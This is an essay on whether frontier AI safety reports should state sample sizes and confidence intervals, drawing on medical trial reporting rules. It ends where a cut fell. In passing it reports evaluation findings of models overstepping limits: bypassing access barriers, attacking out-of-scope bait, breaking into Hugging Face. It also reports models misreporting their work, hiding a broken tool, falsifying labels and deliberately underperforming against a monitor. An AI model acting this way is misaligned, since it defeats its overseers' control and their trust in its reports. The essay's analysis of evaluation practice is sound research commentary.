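# Should frontier AI safety evaluation reports have to state sample sizes and confidence intervals, as medical reporting guidelines ask?

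## What are safety evaluation reports, sample sizes and confidence intervals?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or tends to do it. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable at the time, run many of these tests before a release and publish the results in a system card, which some developers call a model card or model report. Medical journals expect trial reports to state how many patients took part and how uncertain the result is. AI developers often report a percentage without the sample size or the uncertainty. Whether they should have to include both depends partly on statistics and partly on what kind of rule is proposed.

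### What goes into a system card

The developer writes the card and releases it with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, from biological weapons to ordinary coding skill. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Outsiders contribute some evidence. METR (2026), which tests AI models, had ten business days of access to a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, and tried it on five tasks. METR then drafted a summary for that model's card, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.

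Some tests measure dangerous knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions about virology, with images. Human experts average 0.221 on it, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Other tests measure refusal. In one, Anthropic sends the model requests in seven languages that violate Anthropic's usage policy, and calculates the share of replies that don't help with the harm. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%.

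Other tests measure how a model behaves as an agent, carrying out a task on a computer by itself. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI set up office tasks in which the model runs into a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and counted how often the model looked for a way around it. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%.

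Developers base decisions about release, safeguards and access on results like these. OpenAI assesses whether its models reach "High" or "Critical" in several areas of risk. It judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and responded with stricter isolation, encryption of the stored model, closer monitoring and a period of restricted use inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups many of its tests under headings for the rating they inform. GPT-6.2 Astra got a High rating for AI self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol, launched the same day, did not, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

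Anthropic uses thresholds too. A model crosses the CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to make a new one. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Everyone can use Fable, which blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos. Anthropic's November release announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes the same split for the newer versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company treated the model as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, and deployed it with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for Fable.

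No single score settles a threshold decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) described the threshold decisions as "ultimately a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have triggered CB-2, but agreed with the CB-2 decision. If such decisions rest mostly on judgement, a more exact score may change fewer of them than a statistician would hope. But outsiders have little besides the scores to check that judgement against.

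Some scores fall very close to a threshold. Anthropic counts scores above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.87 on one and 0.81 on the other. Readers can't tell whether the 0.01 margin on the second task is meaningful without knowing how many attempts the score is based on. The uncertainty mattered little in this case because Anthropic was already applying CB-1 safeguards as a precaution.

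### The statistical terms

Sample size is the number of independent observations behind a result, and it is of little use unless the report also states what counts as one observation. Anthropic's test of influence operations (covert propaganda campaigns) has 16 scenarios, each of which generates 10 conversations, so the sample size could be given as 16 or 160. Conversations from the same scenario tend to resemble each other, so 160 probably overstates the evidence, while 16 may understate it. In other tests the unit is a question, a single response or a person.

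*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual reason that a score on a fixed list of questions is uncertain. The questions stand in for a much larger, unseen pool of questions that the tester could have asked, and the score is an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. A different draw from that pool would have produced a somewhat different score. The score can also vary because the model may answer the same question differently on another try.

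The standard error measures how much the score would move from draw to draw. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller estimates it as

√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the score gives a 95% confidence interval.

If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. Most people instead read the 95% as the probability that the true value lies inside the one interval in front of them. Ian Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, gave the correct definition in a footnote, used the looser one in the main text, and called the difference largely irrelevant to practical decisions. That seems fair for big tests, because with plenty of data the interval is usually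 close to a Bayesian credible interval, which can correctly be read the looser way. With a small test the two can diverge, because the Bayesian answer then depends more on what the analyst assumed beforehand.

Misreading the bars on a chart, or the figure after a "±", is a more serious mistake. Arawjo pointed out that AI developers often plot one standard error either side of the score. Such a bar captures the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly does. A 95% interval is roughly twice as wide.

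Effect size is how large a difference is. On the refusal test, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% and Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34%, a gap of 1.67 percentage points. Their failure rates were 5.33% and 3.66%, so Fable 5.1 gave nearly 50% more harmful replies. Both descriptions are true but leave different impressions, so it helps to have the underlying rates. Some differences are too small to matter. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59. This reversed their order, but Anthropic did not consider the changes meaningful. The gap of 0.36 between Mythos 5.1 and the human experts is large enough to matter.

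A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if a stated statistical model, usually one of no difference, were true. It is not the probability that there is no difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

A larger difference between two models' scores can be less statistically significant than a smaller one. In an invented comparison by Miller, one model led by 2.5 points on a test of 5,000 questions, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 1.2 to 3.8 points. The other model led by 3.1 points on a test of 164 questions, but the interval ran from a 7.2-point lead to a 1.0-point deficit, so this larger lead could be due to chance.

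The refusal scores are hard to interpret because a label is missing. Anthropic reported 94.67% (± 0.73%) for Fable 5.1 and 96.34% (± 0.16%) for Opus 5, with no explanation of "±" in the table's caption. If the figures are 95% intervals, the two ranges are well apart, and a rough calculation that treats the scores as independent gives a p-value near 1 in 80,000. If they are standard errors, the 95% intervals overlap slightly and the p-value is about 1 in 40. Fable 5.1 looks worse than Opus 5 either way, but the evidence is much stronger in the first case. The second case also shows that the difference between two scores can be significant even when their 95% intervals overlap a little, which many readers of charts misunderstand.

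Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Researchers use it to plan a study, before they have results.

### The same percentage from 33 questions and from 1,000

Take an invented score. A model answers 20 of 33 questions correctly, which is 61%. The simple method above becomes unreliable for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%, so statisticians often prefer a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

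[ p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] ÷ [ 1 + z²/n ]

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.606 and n = 33, the part before the ± is 0.664 and the part after it is 0.177. Dividing both by 1.116 gives 0.595 ± 0.158, so the interval runs from about 44% to 75%. The centre is slightly below the observed 61% because the formula pulls every score toward 50%, more strongly when n is small.

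If the model instead answers 606 of 1,000 questions correctly, the percentage is the same, but the interval runs from about 58% to 64%. With thirty times as many questions, the interval is about five times narrower. Its width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving the width takes about four times as many questions.

Suppose that human experts average 50% on this test, and that the developer has set 70% as the threshold for extra safeguards. If the model gets 606 out of 1,000, the developer can fairly conclude that it beats the expert average and falls below the threshold. A result of 20 out of 33 supports neither conclusion, because a model no better than the experts could easily have produced it, and so could a model whose true score is above 70%. The p-value against the 50% average is about 0.30 for 20 out of 33 and less than one in a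 billion for 606 out of 1,000. A reader who sees only "61%" cannot tell which result it came from.

If the model's true rate is 60%, the short test of 33 questions has only about a one in six chance of showing a statistically significant difference from 50%. Raising that chance to 80%, a common target for power, takes roughly 200 questions. A developer who ran the short test would therefore probably find "no significant difference from experts", even though such a model is better than the experts. This is a particular problem for safety tests, because a small sample makes falsely reassuring results more likely.

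### What a rule could ask for, and how firmly

People who call for sample sizes in AI safety reports may want developers to state the sample size, justify it, or meet a minimum. Stating it is the mildest demand and adds only a few characters to the report, such as "20 of 33" next to "61%". Justifying it means explaining why the sample size was 33. The reason could be a power calculation, the price of each run, or that only 33 good questions exist. A minimum would exclude any result from a smaller sample, or bar the developer from relying on it.

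Miller asks researchers to report the number of questions and the standard error, and to use power analysis to check whether a test is adequate for their research question. Researchers who do this state their sample size and give much of the justification for it, but Miller sets no minimum size.

Someone can consistently want every sample size reported and oppose any minimum. The difference between these positions is clearest when observations are hard to get. For its chemistry assessment, Anthropic reported the views of three experts. Two rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a score of 0. A reader who knows that there were three experts, and that one disagreed completely, can weigh the finding sensibly. A minimum of, say, 30 experts would probably have meant no chemistry panel at all. A minimum would create the same problem for METR's five tasks.

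Rules also differ in strength. Miller's recommendations are advice, which a developer can ignore without facing more than some criticism. Whoever controls an outlet can enforce a condition of publication, as when a medical journal's editor declines a paper that lacks the required details. A developer posts its system card on its own website, so no editor can decline it. The nearest equivalent may be an outside evaluator with a say over its own contribution. METR signed off on the text that went into Anthropic's card, and could in principle withhold its approval from a summary without sample sizes. A legal duty applies whether or not the developer agrees, and a regulator or a court can penalise a breach. Anthropic already lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act among the regimes its compliance framework covers.

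Any of these demands can be made at any of these strengths, and an argument for one combination may not support another. For example, a law requiring developers to state the number of questions would demand little of them but be heavily enforced, whereas developers could decline to follow advice to run at least 200 questions, which would take far more work.

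## What do medical reporting rules require, and who enforces them?

Medicine has rules at each of these strengths, written by different bodies. Journal editors and groups of researchers decide what a published paper should state. Drug regulators decide how much evidence a company needs before it can sell a drug. In the United States, Congress has also required by law that the results of many trials be published. The editors and researchers want authors to state and justify their sample sizes, but it is the regulators who set minimums.

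### The journal editors' recommendations

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) is a group of editors from a small number of general medical journals, including *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*. Many other journals follow its recommendations. In its *Notes for Authors*, the committee asks researchers to put numbers on their findings and to show how uncertain those numbers are, for example with confidence intervals. It warns against relying only on p-values, which leave out "important quantitative information". It also tells researchers to report sample sizes by giving "numbers of observations".

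These requests are old. Bailar and Mosteller quoted nearly the same sentence about uncertainty in their 1988 guide to the committee's statistical advice. The requests are also mild, since that sentence begins "When possible" and the editors specify no confidence level or minimum number of observations.

ICMJE (2017) described its recommendations as a review of best practice meant to help authors and editors. The committee can't penalise a journal that ignores them. Its member journals can reject papers, though, and since 2005 they have agreed not to consider a trial unless the researchers entered it in a public registry by the time the first patient enrolled. They have no such agreement about confidence intervals, so each editor decides whether to send back a paper that lacks them, and many would.

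### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get which treatment. The reporting guideline for these trials, CONSORT, dates from 1996. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) published the current version, a checklist of 30 items, in *CONSORT 2025 statement*. They surveyed 317 people online, mostly statisticians and other specialists in research methods, about the proposed changes, then took the changes to a meeting of 30 experts.

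Under item 16a, which covers planning, authors should report how "sample size was determined, including all assumptions supporting the sample size calculation". Under item 26, which covers results, they should give, for every main and secondary outcome, the number of participants analysed in each group, the number with data available, the result, and "the estimated effect size and its precision (such as 95% confidence interval)". For yes-or-no outcomes, such as death, they should give the effect in both absolute and relative terms.

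A companion document, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, says a justification under item 16a should let a reader redo the sample size calculation. It should give the outcome the calculation was based on, the result the researchers expected in each group and why, the significance level, the power, and any allowance for people dropping out.

One of its examples is a trial of physical activity. The researchers wanted to detect a difference of 2.1 units on a movement sensor, roughly an extra half hour of gentle walking a day. They assumed a standard deviation (the typical spread between people) of 5.3 units, and chose 80% power at the 5% significance level. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

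n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation, δ is the difference to detect, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. It gives about 100 people per group, and the researchers' own figure was 202 in total. They then allowed for losing 20% of participants and for another 20% not complying, which raised the target to 338.

Such calculations depend heavily on guesses. In another of the examples, a trial of hip treatment, the researchers assumed a standard deviation of 14 points. An interim look at the data showed 18, and the target rose from 120 patients to 214. Reports have to state the assumptions as well as the total because a reader who knows only that a trial planned for 120 patients can't tell that the plan was too small.

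The document also rules out calculating a study's power afterwards from its own result. Researchers sometimes do this to explain why a result is not significant, but the calculation has no value and may mislead. The confidence interval already shows which effects are consistent with the data.

One example for item 26 is a trial that compared early with delayed treatment in newborn babies. In the early group, 31.9% of 1,344 babies died or still depended on oxygen on their due date, compared with 38.2% of 1,346 in the delayed group. The early group's rate was 6.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 2.7 to 9.9), or 16% lower in relative terms. Both doctors and lay people tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative figure.

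According to the same document, authors commonly make the mistake of giving a separate interval for each group but none for the difference between them. Anthropic's refusal table has the same layout, with a "±" for each model. A reader who wants to know whether the new model is worse than the old one needs the interval for the difference.

CONSORT does not rule out small trials. Hopewell and colleagues state that it does not recommend how to design, conduct or analyse a trial, and that nobody should use it to grade a trial's quality. A trial with 12 patients could satisfy every item if its authors explained the sample size.

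Journals again handle enforcement. The ICMJE and other editors' organisations endorse CONSORT, and Hopewell and colleagues strongly recommend that authors submit a completed checklist showing where each item appears in the paper. According to the companion document, most journals require or strongly encourage confidence intervals.

### Harms

The 2010 version of CONSORT had a single item on harms. It covered "all important harms", and the word "important" let authors choose which harms to report after they had seen the data. In the 2025 version the item reads "All harms or unintended events in each group".

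The longer rules are in an extension to CONSORT. In *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*, Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023) ask authors to report the number of people in each analysis of harms and to give effect sizes with confidence intervals, as they would for benefits. Authors who leave out an outcome should say why and where to find the data. A new item reads "Report zero events if no harms were observed".

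Their worked table comes from a trial of albiglutide, a diabetes drug. No thyroid cancers occurred among 4,717 patients on the drug or 4,715 on placebo. The table still has a row for thyroid cancer, showing a risk difference of 0, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.001, or about one patient in a thousand either way. A reader learns that the researchers looked for thyroid cancer, how many patients they studied, and roughly how large a difference they could have missed.

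Junqueira and colleagues advise strongly against cut-offs, such as listing only the harms that affected at least 5% of participants. The EQUATOR Network, which collects reporting guidelines for health research, repeats that advice in its guidance on CONSORT. Junqueira and colleagues also want authors to stop calling treatments "safe", because readers may think it means that no harm is possible. The term "safety evaluation" has some of the same weakness, because a good score means only that there were few failures under the conditions of the test.

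Medical researchers usually base a trial's sample size on the main benefit they hope to show, and count harms along the way. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* acknowledges that trials usually lack the power and the length of follow-up to estimate harms well. A report can therefore fully justify the sample size under item 16a even though the trial was far too small to settle whether the drug is dangerous. In an AI safety evaluation, harm is the main outcome, so a developer who copied the usual medical justification could end up with a sample too small to estimate it well.

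The harms extension also had less backing than CONSORT itself. Junqueira and colleagues found that more than 500 journals had endorsed CONSORT, but only a small fraction of those had endorsed its extensions. They proposed moving the harms items into the main checklist partly for that reason, and the 2025 version included several of them.

### Diagnostic tests, the closest relative of a benchmark

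In a diagnostic accuracy study, researchers give a medical test to people whose true condition they establish by a better method, called the reference standard, and count how often the test is right. A benchmark works in much the same way, with questions in place of patients and an answer key in place of the reference standard. The two usual results are sensitivity, the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. Refusal tests involve the same two kinds of accuracy, since a model should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

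STARD is the reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items. Item 18 is "Intended sample size and how it was determined", and item 24 is "Estimates of diagnostic accuracy and their precision (such as 95% confidence intervals)". The first version (2003) had no item on sample size. Bossuyt and colleagues added one so that readers could see how precise a study was meant to be and whether the researchers recruited as many people as they had planned.

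EQUATOR Network's *18. Intended sample size* illustrates the item with a study of scans for growths in the bowel. The researchers expected 12% of the people they screened to have a growth of the relevant size, and expected the scan to detect 80% of those (its sensitivity). They planned to recruit about 600 people, for a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on sensitivity. But only about 72 of the 600 would have such a growth, and sensitivity is calculated from those 72 alone. The simple formula for the standard error of a percentage gives a 95% margin of about 9 points for 72 people and about 3 points for 600. A report that stated "n = 600" beside the sensitivity would be accurate, but it would make the result look three times as precise as it was.

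Many such studies are small. A survey of papers from 2002 in eight leading journals found a median of 118 participants. EQUATOR warns that small studies produce wide confidence intervals, but it doesn't propose a minimum sample size. It explains that reporting guidelines "do not prescribe how research should be designed or conducted".

Two other STARD items would carry over easily to AI. Under item 12a, authors define the cut-off for a positive result, explain why they chose it, and state whether they did so in advance. Anthropic's 0.80 mark on its virology tasks is such a cut-off. Under item 9, authors state whether their participants were a consecutive, random or convenience series. Most benchmark questions would count as a convenience series, because the benchmark's developers wrote or gathered what they could.

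STARD now has a version for medical AI, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) consulted more than 240 people to produce it. It has 40 items, 18 of which they count as new or modified. Most of the changes concern matters such as where the data came from, who labelled them, and whether the system works equally well for different groups. Authors also describe how they trained, validated and tested the system, "detailing sample sizes, when applicable". The two older items on intended sample size and precision are unchanged. *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol with its own copy of the checklist, marks only four STARD items as revised, and those two are not among them.

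*CONSORT-AI*, the equivalent for randomised trials of medical AI, took the same approach. In *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) added 14 items to CONSORT but did not change its wording on sample size and precision. Both groups of specialists looked for what was different about AI and evidently found no reason to require less than the usual statistics.

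STARD is no more binding than CONSORT. Bossuyt and colleagues hope that journals will recommend it and encourage authors to comply. They also suggest that funders and universities could require it. Authors can also fill in the checklist without supplying all the information. One research team posted its copy of *The STARD-AI checklist* with a preprint. The team listed the relevant tables beside the item on precision but left the box for intended sample size empty.

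### The statisticians' advice on p-values

The American Statistical Association (ASA) is a professional society. In 2016 it issued a formal statement on p-values, which Wasserstein and Lazar published as *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*. It has six principles:

1. A p-value can indicate how badly the data fit a specified statistical model.
2. It does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true, or the probability that chance alone produced the data.
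3. Nobody should base a scientific conclusion, or a business or policy decision, only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.
4. Sound inference needs full reporting. Researchers should disclose how many hypotheses they explored and which analyses they ran.
5. A p-value does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result.
6. A p-value by itself is not a good measure of the evidence for or against a model or hypothesis.

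The ASA's statement on p-values is advice. The ASA can't reject a paper or fine a researcher, and journals can adopt the statement's principles or ignore them. The principles don't ban p-values.

Three years later, some of the same people went further. In *Moving to a World Beyond "p < 0.05"* (2019), Wasserstein, Schirm and Lazar urged researchers to stop using the term "statistically significant". Researchers could still report p-values, but should not sort results into two classes by whether the p-value fell below 0.05. The same month, Amrhein, Greenland and McShane made a similar appeal in *Nature*, with more than 800 signatories. The argument for the change is that p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 provide nearly the same evidence, yet researchers often present the first as a discovery and the second as a failure.

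Wasserstein was the ASA's executive director, and some readers mistook the 2019 article for the association's policy. Karen Kafadar, then the ASA's president, set up a task force to clear up the confusion. The task force concluded, in a reply that Benjamini and colleagues published in 2021, that p-values and significance tests "should not be abandoned" if people apply and interpret them properly. It also thought thresholds help when somebody has to act on a result.

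This last point is the most relevant to AI developers, who have to decide whether to release a model and whether it gets extra safeguards. These are yes-or-no decisions, so developers need a threshold, though they could base it on the size of the risk and its uncertainty instead of a p-value. The two camps hardly differ on reporting, since both want researchers to show the uncertainty in their results and neither defends giving a percentage alone.

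### Regulators' minimums and decision rules

A drug regulator can ask for more than a clear report, because a company needs its approval before it can sell the drug. One well-known minimum is ICH E1, a guideline from 1994. The ICH is an international body in which drug regulators and the drug industry agree on common technical standards. E1 applies to drugs that people will take for a long time for conditions that do not threaten their lives. It sets three expectations for the number of people who have taken the drug before approval:

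- about 1,500 in total, including those who took it only briefly
- 300 to 600 for six months
- at least 100 for a year

The guideline gives reasons for the smaller groups. Following 300 to 600 people for six months should reveal delayed harms that affect between 0.5% and 5% of patients. If 100 people take the drug for a year and none has a serious reaction, the true yearly rate is probably no higher than 3%. The minimums therefore reflect a judgement about how common a harm may be before the regulator insists on a good chance of finding it. A company may need more people if there is a specific reason to fear a late or rare harm, and fewer if the disease is rare.

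The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a different approach to diabetes drugs, issuing guidance in December 2008 on how companies should rule out an unacceptable risk to the heart. In 2007 Nissen and Wolski had pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with the drug (95% confidence interval, 3% to 98% higher). Companies had mostly designed their trials to show that such drugs lowered blood sugar, and the trials were too small or too short to settle whether the drugs raised the risk of a heart attack.

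The FDA set thresholds for the upper end of the risk ratio's 95% confidence interval rather than setting a sample size. The risk ratio is the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events on the new drug divided by the risk in the comparison group. If the upper end was above 1.8, the company needed another large trial before approval. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the drug could be approved, but the company would generally have to run a trial afterwards to show that the upper end was below 1.3. If it was already below 1.3, a later trial was generally unnecessary. The estimated ratio also had to be reassuring, and 1.5 was too high even if the upper end was below 1.8.

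This rule makes a small study a problem for the company. If the two groups are of equal size and d events occur in total, the upper end of the interval is roughly

estimated ratio × exp( 1.96 × 2 / √d )

Suppose a drug does no harm to the heart and the trial estimates the ratio at exactly 1.0. With 40 events, the upper end of the confidence interval is about 1.86, so the drug fails the first test, which has a limit of 1.8. With 122 events the upper end is about 1.43, and with 611 it is about 1.17. A company would need roughly 122 events for a 90% chance of getting a harmless drug past the 1.8 limit, and roughly 611 for the 1.3 limit. The FDA didn't have to specify these event counts, because they follow from the limits it chose.

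If a product passes whenever a test finds "no significant difference", the least informative test is the easiest to pass. Small samples create this danger in safety evaluations. Developers would have a reason to run more tests if they instead had to show that the upper end of the confidence interval for a harm rate was below some figure.

The FDA withdrew the guidance in March 2020. By then companies had completed several large trials under it, and none had found the increase in heart attacks and strokes that the FDA had feared. Some of the drugs even protected the heart. The FDA's draft replacement dropped the 1.8 and 1.3 limits and instead proposed minimum exposures, including at least 1,500 patients on the drug for a year and 500 for two years. Supporters of such rules can argue that this one produced good evidence on a question nobody had been able to answer, while opponents can argue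 that it made companies run very large trials to exclude a risk that mostly wasn't there for these drugs.

ICH E1 and the FDA guidance were recommendations, so a company could propose another way to show that its drug was acceptable. Companies still had reason to follow them because the same regulator would decide on their applications.

### The legal duty to post results

Journal editors can't enforce reporting rules on a company that never submits its trial to a journal. The US Congress addressed this in 2007 with section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, and regulations from 2016 fill in the details. The law covers most trials of drugs and medical devices that the FDA regulates, apart from the earliest safety trials of drugs and small feasibility studies of devices. Whoever is responsible for the trial must post the results, good or bad, on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov,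 normally within a year of collecting the last measurement for the main outcome.

For each group, they have to post how many people started the trial and how many finished. For each main and secondary outcome, they post how many people they analysed and the result. An average needs a measure of spread or precision, such as a standard deviation or a 95% confidence interval. If they ran a formal comparison of the groups as part of their planned analysis of the main outcome, they report it with its p-value or its estimate and confidence interval. They also upload the trial's protocol and statistical plan, which usually include the justification for the sample size.

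For harms, they enter the number of people affected and the number at risk. They report all serious events and deaths from any cause, but other events only if more than 5% of a group had them. Junqueira and colleagues advise against this kind of cut-off.

The law doesn't require a confidence interval for a plain count, so someone may post that 12 of 80 patients had an event without giving one. This is a lower standard than CONSORT's, but anyone can calculate the interval from those two numbers. The law also sets no minimum sample size.

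If required results are not reported, the FDA can seek a fine of more than $10,000, and a further fine of that size for each day the results are still missing after 30 days from a formal notice. The National Institutes of Health can withhold grant money. The agencies have seldom used these powers, even though many results have been late.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | What it asks for | Who can enforce it |
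|---|---|---|
| ICMJE recommendations | Numbers of observations; a measure of uncertainty "when possible"; no reliance on p-values alone. No minimum. | Editors of individual journals, if they choose |
| CONSORT 2025 (randomised trials) | How the authors set the sample size; numbers analysed; effect size with its precision. No minimum. | Journals that make it a condition of publication |
| CONSORT Harms 2022 | The same for harms, including harms with zero events. No minimum. | Journals, few of which endorsed it separately |
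| STARD 2015 and STARD-AI (diagnostic accuracy) | Intended sample size and the reason for it; accuracy with its precision. No minimum. | Journals; funders and universities could require it |
| ASA statement, 2016 | Six principles for using p-values, including full reporting. No minimum. | Nobody |
| ICH E1, 1994 (long-term drugs) | About 1,500 people exposed, with 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. | Drug regulators, when they decide on approval |
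| FDA diabetes guidance, 2008 to 2020 | Upper end of the 95% interval for heart risk below 1.8 before approval and below 1.3 after it. | The FDA, until it withdrew the guidance |
| US results-posting law, 2007 | Numbers analysed, results, and harms with the number at risk; spread or precision for averages. No minimum. | The FDA, through fines; the National Institutes of Health, through grants |

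## What do frontier AI safety reports disclose now?

Developers decide how much to disclose about each result in a system card, and the amount varies even within one card. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports some safety results with exact counts, a few with labelled 95% intervals and many as bare percentages. The safety result that OpenAI put near the top of its launch announcement is one of the bare percentages.

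### GPT-6 Astra's 0% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 48%

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, describes a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. A table further down gives the figures as 48.2% and 0.0%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases in either place.

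The test uses ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 challenges in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and planted a second flag in the surrounding test equipment, which the model had no permission to attack. Getting this second flag takes about as much work as solving one of the benchmark's easier problems. OpenAI built the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while attempting difficult ExploitGym problems.

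In the full card, OpenAI explains how it chose the problems and says it planted two services as bait, but it doesn't state how many problems it used or how often each model tried them. A reader can work out a minimum number of attempts for an updated version of the test, which OpenAI added to the card on 22 September. In that version, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the assigned problem legitimately in 0.3% of cases. One success in 285 attempts would round to 0.4%, so Sol must have made at least 286 attempts. These could be single attempts at 286 problems or about ten attempts at each of 29. The second design would provide much less evidence about how the model behaves on other problems.

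The missing number of attempts hardly affects the comparison between the models. Even if each had made only 20 attempts, with Sol attacking the bait in 10 and Astra in none, the p-value would be about 0.0004, so Astra clearly did better on this test. The number matters much more for estimating how far above zero Astra's true rate could be, because a model that misbehaves occasionally can easily get through a short test without a failure.

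OpenAI also gives three different figures for Sol, 48.2% in the announcement, 55.4% in the main part of the card and 59.6% in the September update. The update separates attempts from successes, and Sol succeeded in 53.0% of cases, so the announcement may have used a different definition of going beyond the target. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Each figure is based on 286 trials, so chance would seldom produce a gap as wide as 11 points, and the definition or the set-up probably changed. A confidence interval around any one of these figures would not have revealed such a change.

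A result of zero also depends heavily on the grading. In a later appendix, OpenAI repeated the test with Astra under several simulated time limits. At the four-hour limit, the grader flagged one attempt to attack the bait, which a manual review classed as a false positive. Disclosing the review was good practice, since a single real attempt would change the result from "never" to "rarely". Readers would also need to know whether anybody looked for attacks the grader missed, but OpenAI doesn't say.

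OpenAI revised the card's alignment section six days after publication to say more about its limits. The card now says that a zero rate here "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary", but the announcement makes the 0% claim without that warning.

### How reporting varies within one card

The table compares eight results from the GPT-6 Astra card. Six support conclusions in OpenAI's summary of the model's safety, the virology score informs a capability rating, and the last comes from an outside tester, Apollo Research. The entries are based on the card's text, tables and captions.

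| Result | Items | Runs per item | Interval and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked the planted bait: Sol 55.4%, Astra 0% | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Worked around a warning: Sol 64%, Astra 19% | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in office software: Sol 18.8%, Astra 3.4% | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Refused adversarial cybersecurity prompts: Sol 59.0%, Astra 91.5% | Not stated | Not stated | 95%, method not named |
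| Virology troubleshooting: Astra 55.78%, threshold 31% | 322 questions | Not stated | None |
| Serious flags in simulated coding work: Sol 73, Astra 34 | 54,218 tasks | One per model | None, but exact counts |
| Monitor caught deliberate underperformance: Astra below 11% | 400 questions | Three | 95%, Wilson |
| Falsified data labels: Sol 36 of 100, Astra 17 of 10,000 | One simulated task | 100 and 10,000 | None, but exact counts |

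The office software test shows how a missing count can leave a conclusion unsupported. OpenAI had the models work in email, messaging, sales and other applications, and recorded outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. The results table gives 64 percentages but no counts. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user before acting, and concluded that the policy further reduced Astra's rate of misaligned outcomes, which fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. A developer would need roughly 30,000 independent tasks per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall that small. Sol's fall, from 18.8% to 8.0%, would be convincing with a few hundred tasks per condition.

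The sample size matters even more when a report claims that nothing changed. When OpenAI varied the simulated time limit, Astra worked around warnings in 17.2% of attempts at four minutes, 15.4% at both thirty minutes and four hours, and 15.0% at one year. OpenAI took this as a sign that the time limit makes no meaningful difference. That may well be right, but a small test would often give similar percentages even if the limit did matter.

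In an appendix on two smaller models, OpenAI also describes three safety regressions as not statistically significant. GPT-6 Sol did worse than its predecessor on extremism, and GPT-6 Luna did worse on sexual content involving minors and on self-harm among users under 18. The text doesn't name the significance test or give the p-values or the number of prompts. OpenAI mostly reports improvements without mentioning significance. This uneven treatment matters because a small test can easily miss a real regression. Readers could judge these claims properly if OpenAI stated the smallest regression its tests could detect.

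For two tests of honesty, the main text describes the gap only as a ratio. GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its coding work at four times Astra's rate, and was ten times as likely to hide that its search tool was broken. The search test shows why CONSORT asks for absolute and relative figures together. After OpenAI updated the test, a later appendix gave rates of 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of nearly 50. When one rate is close to zero, a small change in it can also change the ratio a lot. If Astra's rate had been 3.2%, the ratio would have halved, even though Astra would still have admitted the problem about 97% of the time.

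### Where OpenAI gives intervals

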